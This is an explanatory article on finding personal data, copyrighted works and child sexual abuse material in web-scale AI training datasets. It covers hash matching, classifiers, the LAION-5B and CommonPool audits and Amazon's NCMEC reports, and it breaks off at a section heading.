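# Identifying personal data, copyrighted works and abuse imagery in AI training datasets

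## What counts as problematic training data, and why it is hard to find

Developers train AI models on very large collections of text and images, mostly copied from the public web by software. A language model may learn from trillions of words, and an image generator from billions of captioned pictures. Nobody has examined more than a small fraction of this material. Problematic material in these collections has included photographs of child sexual abuse, which are illegal to possess in most countries. The collections also contain private documents, such as passports and medical records, and books, articles and pictures whose owners never agreed to this use.

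Identifying problematic training data is partly an engineering task and partly a legal one. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) lists it first among the unsolved technical questions behind AI regulation, under the name "identification of problematic data".

### From web crawl to dataset

A web-scale dataset is a training set of billions of images or trillions of words that automated crawlers have gathered and that is too large for people to inspect item by item. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (Hong, Hutson and colleagues, 2025) describes how curators built DataComp CommonPool, one of the largest public examples, with 12.8 billion captioned images. They started with web snapshots from 2014 to 2022 from Common Crawl, a non-profit that archives web pages. They extracted the addresses of images and used each image's alt-text, the short description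 a page attaches to a picture for people who cannot see it, as the caption. They then tried to download every image and got 16.8 billion. Automatic filters removed pictures and captions that looked pornographic or toxic, another program marked the position of faces, and a last pass removed images that also appear in standard tests of image models.

Text datasets are built in a similar way. *Auditing Chinese Web-scale Corpora via Sampled BPE Token Statistics* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) lists the usual steps: choose sources, identify the language of each page, filter for quality, drop pages on blocklists and remove duplicates. Software does all of this at scale, and engineers design most of the filters to remove poor training text rather than to find unlawful text. The filters also miss a lot of poor text. *Can an Agent Debug a Web Corpus?* (Šuppa, Vykopal and Kopčan, 2026) examined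 the Slovak part of FineWeb2, a text dataset covering more than a thousand languages, and found that 1,408,437 pages from a single machine-generated spam farm, 5.32% of the Slovak part, had passed every filter.

CommonPool's curators published a table of web addresses and captions, with a script for downloading the images, rather than the images themselves. Image datasets are commonly published as links in this way. *Questions, answered*, by LAION, the non-profit behind the best-known examples, describes its datasets as "simply indexes to the internet" and explains that LAION discarded the photographs after computing how well each one matched its caption. Publishing links means the publisher doesn't have to maintain an enormous archive. It also lets the publisher place responsibility for the images elsewhere. Hong and colleagues recount that when someone found their own leaked medical records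 through LAION-5B, a set of five billion image links, one of the dataset's creators answered that the hosting website was responsible.

A dataset of image links is awkward to audit because the auditor has to download the images first. Links stop working and pages change, so two people who download from the same table a year apart end up with different datasets. CommonPool's licence covers only the table, and the images keep their original terms. Deleting a row from the table does not remove copies that earlier users have already made.

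### Two senses of "problematic"

Reuel and colleagues use "problematic" in two ways. Data can be problematic by inclusion, when a sample violates a legal or ethical principle simply by being in the dataset. Their examples are copyright and privacy violations, inherently harmful material, and data poisoning, where an attacker plants samples to corrupt a model. Poisoning is a slightly odd fit, since a planted sample does its damage through training. Data can also be problematic by effect, when training on them makes the model worse or more dangerous, such as vaccine disinformation that the model goes on to repeat or error-ridden text in a language with few good sources. Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, acted on this second concern when it removed cyberattack material from the training of its model Kimi K3.1 Pro. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking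 skills*, reported that the model then solved 81% of the tasks in a hacking test, against 90.5% for a version trained with that material left in.

A developer can measure how material affects a model by training one model with it and another without it. This experiment cannot establish that a photograph breaches someone's privacy, and one copy is enough for a breach. Finding data that are problematic simply because they are in the dataset means judging individual items.

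An item of training data often does not contain the information needed to tell whether it is problematic. Hong and colleagues distinguish several people a single web image may involve: the data subject, whom it is about; the data owner, who usually made it and holds the copyright; and the uploader, who put it online.

Whether a résumé in a training dataset is problematic depends partly on who posted it and what its subject expected to happen to it, which the page itself may not show. A job-seeker might post her résumé on her own website because she wants strangers to read it, but a recruiter could leak an identical page. She may also have taken the page down once she found work, while a crawler's snapshot from 2014 preserves it. Where she lives matters too. Some privacy laws exempt "publicly available" information, an exemption that Hong and colleagues want lawmakers to rethink. Under European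 law, information about an identifiable person remains personal data even after she has published it.

If a photographer licenses a picture to a magazine and a stranger copies it onto a blog, a crawler that collects the copy records the blog's address. The licence can't be determined from the picture, and the blog may state a false one. If the dataset also contains the magazine's copy, it has two identical files with different histories. To decide whether either copy is allowed in the dataset, a reviewer needs to know the terms of the original licence and who granted it, and to judge whether the law allows training without permission.

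A news photograph of a named child in hospital is harder still. A newspaper uploaded it, perhaps lawfully, but a picture agency may own the copyright, and it may be unclear whether the parents consented, and to what. Privacy laws commonly make allowances for journalism, but these may not cover a training set assembled years later. The name is in the caption, while the face and the hospital bed are in the picture, so a program that examines text and images separately could pass both.

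For all three kinds of data, a program can at best pick out candidates, such as documents laid out like résumés. Whether a candidate is problematic depends on contracts, consents, dates and places of residence. Abuse imagery is the closest to an exception, because the picture itself is usually enough to decide.

### The four open problems

Reuel and colleagues divide the task into four problems, one of which is detection by someone who has the training data. They see the main difficulty for developers with that access as writing criteria concrete enough for a program to apply. A social security number is easy to catch because it has a fixed format, but identifying copyright infringement requires knowledge of the law, a judgement about how much similarity is too much, and some idea of what the data are for.

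Regulators and outside auditors mostly have to detect problematic material without access to the training data, so they rely on the model's behaviour. Membership inference, for instance, estimates from a model's responses whether a given sample was in its training set. Creators can also plant watermarks in their work and look for traces of them later. Reuel and colleagues judge that existing approaches lack robustness.

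Provenance is the record of where a sample came from, who made it and under what licence. The photograph on the blog shows why this record matters. People who merge datasets often merge the licences too and misstate them, so even a developer who wants to comply cannot tell what the terms are. People can reconstruct the record by hand, but the work is slow and has covered only some collections.

The last problem is silent removal, which means deleting harmful items from a published dataset without revealing which items they were. If the dataset is a table of links, anyone who kept the old version can compare it with the new one, and the missing rows give them a list of addresses where abuse images may still be online. LAION (2024) faced this problem when it released Re-LAION-5B, a cleaned version of LAION-5B. The obvious remedy is to conceal the changes, but that removes open change logs,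 which are one of the few ways outsiders can check what a dataset's publisher has done.

All four raise a question of size. Reuel and colleagues ask how any method can scale to trillions of tokens, the words and word fragments that software splits text into for a model.

### Matching and searching

The simplest detection tool is pattern matching, which looks for a fixed form, such as the digits and hyphens of a social security number. Hash matching finds known files by computing a short fingerprint, or hash, of each file and comparing it with a list of hashes of previously identified material. A cryptographic hash changes completely if a single pixel changes, whereas a perceptual hash stays similar when someone resizes or recompresses the image. To find uncatalogued material with no fixed form, developers use a classifier, a model that scores how likely an item is to belong to a category.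 Whoever runs the classifier chooses the score above which it flags an item.

For text, researchers have also built search engines over whole training sets. *The ROOTS Search Tool* (Piktus, Akiki and colleagues, 2023) introduced one that covers the 1.6 terabytes of text used to train BLOOM, an openly developed language model. People can search for their own names or passages they wrote, see snippets of up to 128 words, and flag a result as an infringement. Because others could use the same search engine to find leaked personal details, the tool blanks out those it recognises. Flagging a result did not guarantee its removal, because the project's arrangements for governing the data ended with the project.

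Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues (2023), in *What's in My Big Data?*, extended counting and searching to ten English datasets totalling more than 35 terabytes. The next obstacle was the size of the search index. Exact search at this scale usually relies on a suffix array, a list of every position in the text, sorted alphabetically by the words that follow. This puts all occurrences of a phrase side by side, so a program can find them by repeatedly halving the list, much as one looks up a word in a dictionary. But a suffix array takes up several times as much space as the text. The University of Washington's Allen School (2026) estimated that storing one for the whole internet would cost about $500,000 a month with earlier methods. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Infini-gram mini*, used a compressed index from genetics that takes up only 44% as much space as the text. They indexed 46 terabytes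 in 50 days on one machine. They estimated that indexing all of Common Crawl, about a thousand terabytes, would take 1,200 machine-days, which is well within a large company's means.

Exact search now works on datasets of trillions of tokens, but inexact copies are still hard to find. Infini-gram mini finds only identical strings, and even the capitalization must match. OLMoTrace, which Liu, Blanton and colleagues presented in *OLMoTrace* (2025), traces a model's output back to verbatim matches in its training data. Tests in *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) showed that it lost the source of longer stretches of code once someone had renamed the variables.

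*SoftMatcha 2* (Yoneda, Matsushita and colleagues, 2026) searches 1.4 trillion tokens for near matches, usually in under 0.3 seconds. The program builds variants of the query word by word, substituting words of similar meaning, and keeps the number of candidates manageable by dropping each variant as soon as it no longer appears in the text. In a search for test questions that had leaked into training data, exact matching flagged 338 of 2,564 questions, and near matching added 36, of which 29 were confirmed on inspection. The method substitutes one word at a time, so it cannot match "U.S." with "United States". Its index takes up 21.6 terabytes for 6.7 terabytes of text.

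All of these tools need a query and a dataset that someone is willing to open. A novelist can search for her own sentences, but no query can find every medical record whose subject did not agree to its publication.

### The arithmetic of rare items

Searching without a specific query requires a classifier, or a pattern broad enough to act like one, so error rates matter. Recall is the share of items in a category that the tool flags. Precision is the share of flagged items that belong to the category. The false-positive rate is the share of items outside the category that the tool flags. The base rate is the category's share of the whole dataset, and it affects precision far more than most people expect.

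Suppose a dataset holds 5 billion images, of which one in a million is abusive. Suppose also that a classifier has a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, which would be respectable for most purposes.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abusive | 4,500 | 500 | 5,000 |
| Harmless | about 5 million | about 4.995 billion | about 5 billion |

Of the roughly 5,004,500 flagged pictures, 4,500 would be true positives, a precision of about 0.09%. A reviewer would look at about 1,100 pictures to find each true positive. At ten seconds a picture, reviewing them all would take about 14,000 hours, or nearly seven years of full-time work for one person.

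With recall *r*, base rate *b* and false-positive rate *f*, the general formula is

precision = *rb* / (*rb* + *f*(1 − *b*)).

Precision reaches one half when *f*(1 − *b*) equals *rb*. For a rare category, the false-positive rate must therefore fall roughly to the base rate. Here it would have to fall to about one in 1.1 million, a thousandfold reduction. Raising recall to 100% would still leave precision at only 0.1%. Applying a second classifier to the flagged images alone would raise precision to about 45% if it had the same error rates and its errors were independent of the first's. The real gain would be smaller, because classifiers trained on similar examples tend to misclassify the same images.

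How much these false positives matter depends on the purpose. A developer who only wants a cleaner training set can delete everything the classifier flags, which removes 90% of the abuse images and only a thousandth of the data. An auditor who wants to report a crime, or to state how much abuse material a dataset contains, cannot use a list in which 999 of every 1,000 flagged images are false positives.

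Real audits have the same problem. Elazar and colleagues searched their ten datasets for phone numbers by pattern matching and checked 100 hits from each by hand. Precision was 100% in S2ORC, a collection of scientific papers, and 7% in a set of LAION image captions. In peS2o, a cleaned-up descendant of S2ORC, it was 31%, plausibly because cleaning had removed most of the real phone numbers and left other strings of digits that resemble them. Precision measured on one dataset is therefore poor evidence of precision on another.

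Using a stronger classifier is possible but expensive. Šuppa and colleagues calculated that having a language model judge each of 26.5 million Slovak pages would cost between $12,000 and $90,000. At the same rates, five billion pages would cost between $2 million and $17 million for each new crawl. They instead had an AI agent explore the data and write rules for the defects it noticed, at under $3 a run. The seven rules scan all the Slovak pages in 0.7 seconds because they reuse measurements from earlier processing, and a native speaker's labels supported six of them. But those six rules catch spam farms and Czech text filed as Slovak, which recur thousands of times in a recognisable form, while a single leaked medical record has no such pattern to detect.

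Recall is harder to measure than precision because it requires finding what the tool missed, not just inspecting what it flagged. Šuppa and colleagues did not try to measure it. In the invented example, the 500 missed images lie among nearly five billion others, so a reviewer drawing at random would expect to go through ten million before finding one. Sampling works much better for common material. Zhang and colleagues estimated the shares of pornography, gambling and other spam in Chinese web text from a 0.25% sample, with a relative error of about 4%. The same fraction of the invented dataset would contain about a dozen of its 5,000 abusive images. If someone could recognise them among 12.5 million pictures, that would be enough to estimate roughly how many there are in total, but it would not help to locate the rest.

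## Finding child abuse images by matching and by classifying

Hash matching can find copies of child sexual abuse material (CSAM) in training data if police or a child-protection organisation has already confirmed what the original image shows and added its hash to a list. Only a classifier can flag images that are on no list, because the abuse is recent, nobody has reported the picture, or someone made it with AI. A match is stronger evidence than a classifier's score, since a trained person has already looked at the original.

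Three non-profits supply many of the lists. The US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) runs the CyberTipline, to which American online services must report suspected CSAM. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection (C3P) and Britain's Internet Watch Foundation search for the material and work to get it taken down.

### What researchers may lawfully do

Auditors normally download a sample of a dataset and label what they find, but downloading CSAM can itself be a crime because most countries prohibit possessing it. David Thiel, then chief technologist of the Stanford Internet Observatory, said in an interview that researchers may not search for the material and must report any they come across (Hendrix, 2023, *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data*). People who worked with web-scale image datasets had suspected for some time that the datasets contained CSAM,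 but Thiel said the evidence was anecdotal and nobody had tried to count the images.

The law is less clear about people who hold the material without knowing it. Thiel pointed out that possession laws usually target more intentional conduct than having a thousand such images among almost six billion on a set of hard drives. He thought nobody was quite sure how the laws applied to such cases.

These restrictions also limit who can build a classifier, because training one requires examples that most organisations cannot lawfully hold. Kale, Portnoff and colleagues, in *Child Safety Necessitates New Approaches to AI Safety*, add that no public benchmark exists for comparing tools, and that reviewing the images can cause lasting psychological harm, including post-traumatic stress. Researchers who want to measure CSAM in a dataset therefore have to work with web addresses and fingerprints, and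 leave viewing the images to an organisation with legal permission.

### The search of LAION-5B

Thiel (2023), in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, applied this approach to LAION-5B, parts of which had been used to train the Stable Diffusion image generators. An outside party had reported suspicious entries to his group. None matched a known image, but he began building a larger search in September 2023.

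Thiel mainly used PhotoDNA, Microsoft's perceptual hashing service. He submitted only the address of each image, and Microsoft's servers fetched it and compared its fingerprint with those of known CSAM, so his own machines never held the image. Thiel recalled that the service accepted five addresses a second by default. At that rate, checking all 5.8 billion links would have taken about 37 years, so he had to choose which ones to check.

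Thiel began with the entries that LAION's filter had scored as most likely to be sexually explicit. When PhotoDNA found a match, he sent its address to C3P, whose staff could lawfully view the image. They rejected false matches and noted images in which they could not judge the person's age. Thiel then searched for entries with content similar to the confirmed images, which gave him hundreds of thousands of new candidates to submit to PhotoDNA. The confirmed set had to be accurate because, as he told Hendrix, an unrelated image, such as a photograph of a toaster, would have spoiled the next round.

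Some candidates matched nothing on the lists but could still have been abusive. Thiel ran these through a classifier from Thorn, a child-safety non-profit, and sent the highest-scoring addresses to C3P. He also compared cryptographic hashes stored in the dataset with a list from NCMEC. This check doesn't require a working link, but it finds only files identical to the listed ones.

News reports gave different totals because they counted different things. 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse* gave both main figures, 3,226 suspected instances and the 1,008 of those that outside bodies had validated. The larger figure counts dataset rows, and the same picture can appear in several rows.

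Both figures are lower bounds. According to The Register's *Study uncovers presence of CSAM in popular AI training dataset* (2023), Thiel's team examined just over 32 million entries, about half a percent of the dataset, and called the result "a significant undercount". About 30% of the links they tried were dead. If abusive images had disappeared at that rate, the original number would have been about 43% higher than the number found, and Thiel expected abusive images to disappear faster. He said his gut feeling was that the true figure was two to five times what he had found.

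LAION had tried to filter the data with software that compared each image with a list of unwanted concepts, but some of these were legal categories, which a model trained on pictures and captions is unlikely to recognise. Thiel thought a child-safety organisation could have helped LAION remove every known abuse image while it was assembling the dataset.

### Removing the links without publishing them

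LAION took the dataset down on 19 December 2023. It complained that Stanford had known of the findings for weeks or months, but that LAION heard of them only one day before publication, from a Bloomberg journalist. It said researchers who find a security problem normally warn the affected organisation first. However, LAION already knew the dataset might contain such material. 404 Media's *Massive AI Dataset Back Online After Being ‘Cleaned’ of Child Sexual Abuse* quotes LAION's lead engineer telling a researcher that LAION had tried to remove illegal images but "there's no guarantee all of them are out".

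LAION released the cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, on 30 August 2024. C3P and the Internet Watch Foundation supplied 16.2 million hashes, and Thiel added about 3,100 from his own search. LAION compared these with cryptographic hashes of its images, which it had computed in early 2023 to guard against attackers swapping the pictures behind the links. It removed 2,236 links, including the 1,008 from Thiel's report, without opening any of them.

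LAION's figure of 2,236 is an upper bound only on the links that its partners already knew about. As an estimate of all the CSAM in LAION-5B, it is another lower bound, because a cryptographic hash misses a known image if anyone has resized it, and no list includes images that nobody has reported. LAION calls the figure a "strict upper bound" and says it refutes claims that the dataset held many thousands of links to CSAM. LAION also argues that the 1,228 links beyond Thiel's 1,008 are very likely dead, since he had used the same C3P information and counted only live links. But he had examined a small part of the dataset, so some of the 1,228 may have been live links that he never tried. Even if a link is dead, a developer who downloaded the image in 2022 may still have a copy.

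LAION also had to remove the abusive links without revealing which ones they were. Thiel first expected simply to delete them, but then realised that the repository's change log would expose them. LAION therefore also deleted entries that both its explicit-image filter and a list of suspicious caption words had flagged. In all, it deleted about 65 million rows, only about one in 29,000 of them because of a hash match. Someone with an old copy can compare it with the new version and delete every row that differs, without learning which of them were abusive. A stricter version leaves out 176 million rows, including most of the pornography.

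This is a workable form of silent removal, and it removed only 1.1% of LAION's dataset. It requires a large group of similar entries that the dataset can do without. Outsiders also have to trust LAION's count of how many deletions were matches.

Smaller datasets can go unchecked for years. In October 2025 *Child sexual abuse and exploitation images identified in dataset*, from the Canadian Centre for Child Protection (C3P), reported on NudeNet, a collection of more than 700,000 images that researchers use to train software to recognise nudity. It had been available for download since June 2019. C3P found nearly 680 images that it knew or suspected to be abusive or otherwise harmful images of minors, including more than 120 of known victims. That is about one image in a thousand, compared with one in 2.6 million for the matches in LAION-5B. A higher rate is unsurprising in a collection of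 explicit pictures. This count is also a minimum, because C3P did not look for abuse images that were new to it.

More than 250 academic works had cited NudeNet, used it, or used a classifier trained on it. C3P looked at 50 of them and found that 13 had used the images and 29 had used the classifier. Some of these researchers probably possessed illegal images while building tools to keep explicit material off the internet. Matching against existing lists would have found many of the images before anyone published the dataset.

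### Amazon's million reports

A large company can scan its data against hash lists before training, as Amazon did throughout 2025. According to The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material*, a Bloomberg investigation, NCMEC received 4,700 AI-related reports in 2023, 67,000 in 2024 and more than a million in 2025. Most of the 2025 reports came from Amazon. The company said that all of its reports came from matching against known images of real victims, that none involved AI-generated material, and that it had removed the flagged items before training.

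Amazon also said that it had deliberately used an "over-inclusive threshold", which produced "a high percentage of false positives". Whoever runs the matching decides how similar two perceptual hashes must be to count as a match. A looser threshold catches more altered copies of known images, but also more unrelated pictures. Amazon did not say what percentage of its reports were false, so nobody can work out from the reports how much CSAM its data contained.

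The loose setting was sensible for cleaning a training set but bad for reporting crimes. Fallon McNulty, who runs the CyberTipline, said that Amazon's reports contained almost nothing about where the material came from or whether it was still online, so NCMEC couldn't trace it or ask anyone to take it down. Amazon replied that it had obtained the data from outside sources and did not have the details that would make a report useful. American law requires companies to report suspected CSAM but doesn't require them to include that information.

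Riana Pfefferkorn, a Stanford researcher who had studied how companies report AI-related abuse material, blamed both organisations. The reporting form had a single box marked "Generative AI", which companies ticked for AI-generated images, for users' requests to a chatbot and for real photographs in training data. Amazon filed 380,000 of the 485,000 reports with that box ticked in the first half of 2025. When NCMEC released the figures, the *New York Times* presented the total as a flood of AI-generated images. Pfefferkorn points out in *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* that at least 78% of the reports involved no AI-generated material at all. The mistake went uncorrected for six months and was repeated in the press release for a US Senate bill on keeping CSAM out of AI models. NCMEC had known for at least a year that the box was ambiguous.

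NCMEC told Pfefferkorn that it was rebuilding its reporting system, but that a better form would not help if companies left it empty. Amazon's reports had lacked even the matched file and its hash. This weakens Amazon's defence, because although data bought from a supplier may well arrive without a record of its origin, a matching system needs both the file and its hash to find a match. NCMEC also said it had learned about the false positives only the week before. Pfefferkorn thought Amazon should have explained all this when it started scanning, and wondered whether NCMEC had ever asked.

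Google and OpenAI told Bloomberg that they also scan training data and have reported suspected CSAM from it. Meta said it scans but did not say whether it had found any. Anthropic said it scans and has had nothing to report. According to NCMEC, the other companies together made only "a handful of reports" about training data, and these had enough detail to pass on to the police. None of the figures include the number of items scanned, so it is hard to tell whether these companies had cleaner data, stricter thresholds or narrower searches.

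### Classifiers for images on no list

Until late 2026, companies that made CSAM classifiers published very little about how well the classifiers worked. On 16 November, OpenAI released a classifier, free to organisations it approves, along with a model card, which describes how a model was built and tested. NCMEC had helped to train and evaluate the classifier on restricted data from past cases. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) reports a test on images uploaded by users. OpenAI estimated from this test that the new classifier would flag 48% fewer images than its existing tool while finding about the same number of abusive ones, which would nearly double precision.

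The test is weak evidence of how the classifier would perform on a web-scale dataset. Pictures uploaded to an AI service are a different mix from those crawled from the web, where abuse may be far rarer. One early user, the AI company fal, found that 72% of the classifier's high-confidence flags were previously unknown CSAM. Precision that high would be surprising in a web crawl. In the earlier example of five billion images with one in a million abusive, a reviewer would still look at more than 500 pictures for each true positive even if the precision doubled. OpenAI also warns in its card that precision on a test set can differ greatly from precision in use, according to *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026) by ROOST, which makes free moderation software. ROOST adds that the classifier does worse on images of the youngest children and that OpenAI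 has not tested it on video.

Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026) report in *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* that the main detection signal had a recall of 61.3% on abuse images tagged as showing Black children, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for other racial groups. It therefore missed images of Black children between two and a half and four times as often. If a developer cleaned a training set with this classifier and the same rates held, images of Black children would make up a larger share of the remaining abuse images than of the original ones.

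Rodriguez and colleagues praise OpenAI for publishing the gap and expect that other classifiers have similar gaps that their makers have not disclosed. They have some stake in the classifier, since one of them, Camille François, works at ROOST, whose software gives organisations access to it. Still, without published results nobody can say whether a competitor's classifier does better. Many people who assemble datasets also cannot use OpenAI's classifier, because OpenAI approves only organisations that can review flagged images and report them to NCMEC. A university laboratory may be able to do neither.

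### When lawful images are enough

Even perfect removal might not stop a model from producing abuse imagery. According to Fortune (2023), researchers thought before Thiel's report that image generators produced it by combining what they had learned from adult pornography with what they had learned from ordinary photographs of children. An image generator can similarly draw an astronaut on a horse without having seen one. Thiel wrote that the CSAM in LAION-5B probably had some influence on models, but that the amount did not show that it had a drastic effect beyond the models' ability to combine the two concepts. He added that repeated copies of the same picture are also a problem because they reinforce images of specific victims.

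This is an argument for removing more than the illegal images, such as all pornography or all pictures of children. Removing all pictures of children is difficult. Cretu (2025) and seven colleagues found that current detectors miss some of them. The researchers could not lawfully test whether a model trained on the filtered data could produce abuse imagery, so they tested pictures of children wearing glasses instead. The model could still produce these after only a few more attempts. This is a reasonable test of whether a model can combine a child with something else, but it cannot show how well the result carries over to abuse imagery, because the training data contain different amounts of material related to abuse and to glasses.

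Removing only some of the abuse images from a dataset may still help. Kale and colleagues cite research suggesting that an image model needs a certain number of examples before it can combine concepts, so partial cleaning may work if it leaves fewer than that. They treat the size of the effect as an open problem. Cleaning a dataset does not change models that people have already downloaded. Thiel estimated that thousands of models descended from Stable Diffusion 1.5, which its developers had trained on LAION-5B with little filtering. ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say* reported that the company Runway withdrew the original from a public hosting site only in August 2024. Users can also train a downloaded model further on abuse images they supply.

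Removal is still necessary, because possession is a crime whatever the model learns, and because each copy keeps a record of someone's abuse in circulation. It is difficult to test whether removal also makes a model safe. The direct method would be to ask the model for abuse imagery and see whether it produces any, but Kale and colleagues note that deliberately generating such images is illegal. The usual techniques for recovering training images from a model rely on the same kind of request, which they say violates US law. They want researchers to develop audits that produce no images, such as examining a model's internal workings for signs that it can combine the two concepts, but nobody has yet shown that this works for CSAM.

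## Finding personal data

Child-protection organisations keep lists of known abuse images, but nobody keeps a list of everyone's private details, so software has to look for personal data by its form. This is unreliable because the software can flag digits that only look like an identifier and miss a sentence that identifies someone without a name or number. Whether the law protects the information depends on where the person lives, who published it and who is using it now.

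The two common methods of finding personal data, pattern rules and named-entity recognition, would both get this invented line of web text wrong: "Valve 415-555-0142 went to the island's only midwife, who is still off work after her stroke." A pattern rule for American phone numbers, which matches three digits, three digits and four digits separated by hyphens, would flag the valve's part number. Named-entity recognition uses a model trained on labelled text to mark the names of people, places and organisations, so it would miss the midwife, who isn't named. But everyone on the island knows who had the stroke, and European law would treat the sentence as health data about an identifiable person.

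Real text produces the same false alarms. *Beyond Single-Turn Privacy* (2026) reports that a scan of 1.8 million lines of Wikipedia text found 65 strings shaped like email addresses. All were ordinary text, such as "folding@home", the name of a computing project. Another 14 strings looked like phone numbers, most of them ISBNs.

Better rules reduce false matches but don't eliminate them. In 2023 Subramani, Luccioni and colleagues compared detection methods on two large text datasets, C4 and the Pile, and Elazar and colleagues based their own rules on that work. Subramani, Ghate and Diab refined the rules further in *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models* (2026). Their rules reject a phone number if its area code doesn't exist or if a word such as "ISBN" appears nearby. On the Pile, these rules flagged 16.4 million email addresses and 1.28 million phone numbers. From hand-checked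 samples, the researchers estimated that 12.6 million of the email addresses but only about 278,000 of the phone numbers were real. One number that still causes false matches is 2147483647, the largest value that many programs can store as a whole number, because it begins with the area code for Dallas. The researchers measured only precision, the share of flagged items that were real, so the number of real details the rules missed is unknown.

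### The CommonPool audit

Hong and colleagues used both methods to audit CommonPool, the dataset of 12.8 billion image links. In April 2025 they took a random 0.1% of it, or 12.8 million samples. They ran text-recognition software on the images and then applied Presidio, a free Microsoft tool that combines pattern rules with named-entity recognition, to the captions and the recognised text. Presidio flagged names in 1.3 million captions and in the text of 3.3 million images. It also flagged random strings of digits as identity numbers and bank accounts, so the researchers counted only documents they had confirmed by eye.

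The researchers' most careful count was of résumés. They searched the recognised text for terms such as "curriculum vitae" and found 3,770 matching images, of which 3,634 could still be downloaded. Of these, 805 were legible résumés or cover letters that did not look fake. The researchers then searched for each person online and kept the 168 documents that shared at least three details besides the name, such as a job title, a city and a graduation year, with a public profile or news article under the same name.

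The sample was a thousandth of the dataset, so its 168 résumés suggest about 168,000 in total. Counts of rare items vary between random samples, with a standard deviation of roughly the square root of the count, here about 13. A plain 95% interval would extend about two standard deviations either side, but Hong and colleagues widened theirs to about 32 résumés either side because they were making several estimates at once. Their interval is 136 to 200 résumés in the sample, or 136,000 to 200,000 in CommonPool.

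The interval accounts only for sampling error. It doesn't account for résumés that the search missed or those of real people with no public profile. Scaling up the 805 instead would give about 800,000. A separate search of the captions found about 14,000 more candidates, too many for the researchers to check.

Most of the 168 résumés gave contact details, and some gave a religion, a disability, a criminal record or a passport number. Some also included information about other people, such as referees and the applicant's children. Elsewhere in the sample the researchers found driving licences, passports, and credit cards with the holder's name and security code. One image of a military document included a social security number. An account in the document holder's name had posted the image on social media, but CommonPool linked to a copy on another website, so deleting the post would not have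 removed that copy.

The audit also found children's passports and birth certificates, and a photograph of a named child in hospital, similar to the earlier example, with a caption that also gave the child's condition. Many of these images came from news articles or blogs.

Some personal data was in the image files' metadata. Cameras often record where and when a photograph was taken, and CommonPool's download tool extracts this information. About 102,000 sampled images had a location field. Hong and colleagues re-examined 5,000 of them and found exact coordinates in 28.6%. About 6% of the files with coordinates also contained a full name. If those rates hold across the dataset, CommonPool links to roughly 29 million images with exact coordinates.

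CommonPool's curators tried to protect people by blurring faces. They ran a face detector over every image and published the position of each face it found. The download tool blurs these faces unless the user turns blurring off. In the curators' own tests, the detector had a precision of 75.87% and a recall of 90.53%. About a quarter of what it marked was not a face, which does little harm, but it missed nearly one face in ten. A commercial detector from Amazon did better, with 86.09% precision and 93.75% recall.

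Hong and colleagues ran Amazon's detector on 100,000 random samples and looked at the 1,445 images in which it found a face and the curators' detector had found none. People sorted these by hand and found that 854 showed real human faces, while the rest were drawings or false detections. Scaled up to the full dataset, that is about 109 million images, with an interval of 100 to 119 million. Most of the missed faces were tiny, and many would not identify anyone. But this too is a lower bound, because it omits faces that both detectors missed. Blurring also leaves names in the captions, and the published face positions make it easier to extract the faces.

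Overall, the audit undercounts personal data. Its text analysis covered only English, and Presidio misses personal details that fit no pattern. Having to check everything by hand also limited the study to millions of samples rather than billions.

### "It was already public"

A common defence of scraping is that all this material was already online. The argument has four premises:

1. The information was on the open web when the crawler copied it.
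2. The person it describes chose to put it there.
3. People who publish information give up any privacy interest in how others use it.
4. Copying the information into a dataset exposes it no further.

If all four are true, using the information harms nobody's privacy.

The information was usually on the open web, although this is hard to confirm later. One website that supplied about 0.4% of CommonPool's links, or some 50 million, now shows a login page, and Hong and colleagues could not tell whether it did at the time of the crawl. The people described often did not choose to publish the information, including those whose medical records were leaked, the referees named on a résumé and nearly all the children.

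Philosophers and lawyers mostly disagree with the claim that publishing information gives up privacy. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity defines privacy as information flowing according to the norms of the setting in which someone shared it. One caption in CommonPool names a high-school student at a queer event. The student had supplied the picture for a news article and given an interview for it. On Nissenbaum's account, the student agreed to appear in that article and can reasonably object to other uses.

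Most of the résumé links in CommonPool for which the researchers could find an archive record were online before 2022, when few job-seekers could have expected anyone to train an image generator on their applications. A defender of scraping could argue that norms change, as they did when people came to accept search engines copying their pages. This is a fair point about material posted today, but a weaker one about material as old as CommonPool's.

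Legal scholars use the idea of practical obscurity to argue that copying public data can increase people's exposure. Facts scattered over many websites are hard to find, which protects people even when every page is public. Gathering the facts in one place removes that protection. Hong and colleagues note that a tool for searching LAION-5B by text, which its creators offered so that people could find their own pictures, worked just as well for finding other people's.

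How much exposure a dataset adds depends on such tools, because a single photograph among 12.8 billion is hard to find without them. It also depends on what models memorise. Subramani and colleagues took 483 verified email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses from the Pile and gave models trained on it the text that came before each one. The largest model reproduced 13.6% of them exactly, and the smallest 2.7%. Some of these details can therefore be recovered from models, although extracting them this way requires knowing or guessing the preceding text.

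The argument works best for public figures. About 113,000 of the sampled images mention celebrities, Donald Trump far more often than anyone else. A president loses little privacy when a training set includes a news photograph of them, but a crawler collects that photograph and the leaked medical record in the same way. The argument can justify using some of the data, but nobody has a reliable way to separate that data from the rest.

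CommonPool's curators relied partly on the data being public. They also said that the dataset was for academic research and that they did not condone training deployed models on it. They disclosed that it very probably contained sensitive data. People could search for their own material and ask for its removal through a service called Spawning AI.

These are real measures, and openness also helps, since Hong and colleagues could audit CommonPool only because its curators had published it. But the measures are weak protection for the people in the data. The licence on the table of links allows commercial use, and users had downloaded CommonPool and related datasets 2.2 million times. An opt-out helps only people who already suspect that their data is there. The disclosure warns the dataset's users but doesn't reach the people in the data.

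### Public data under the law

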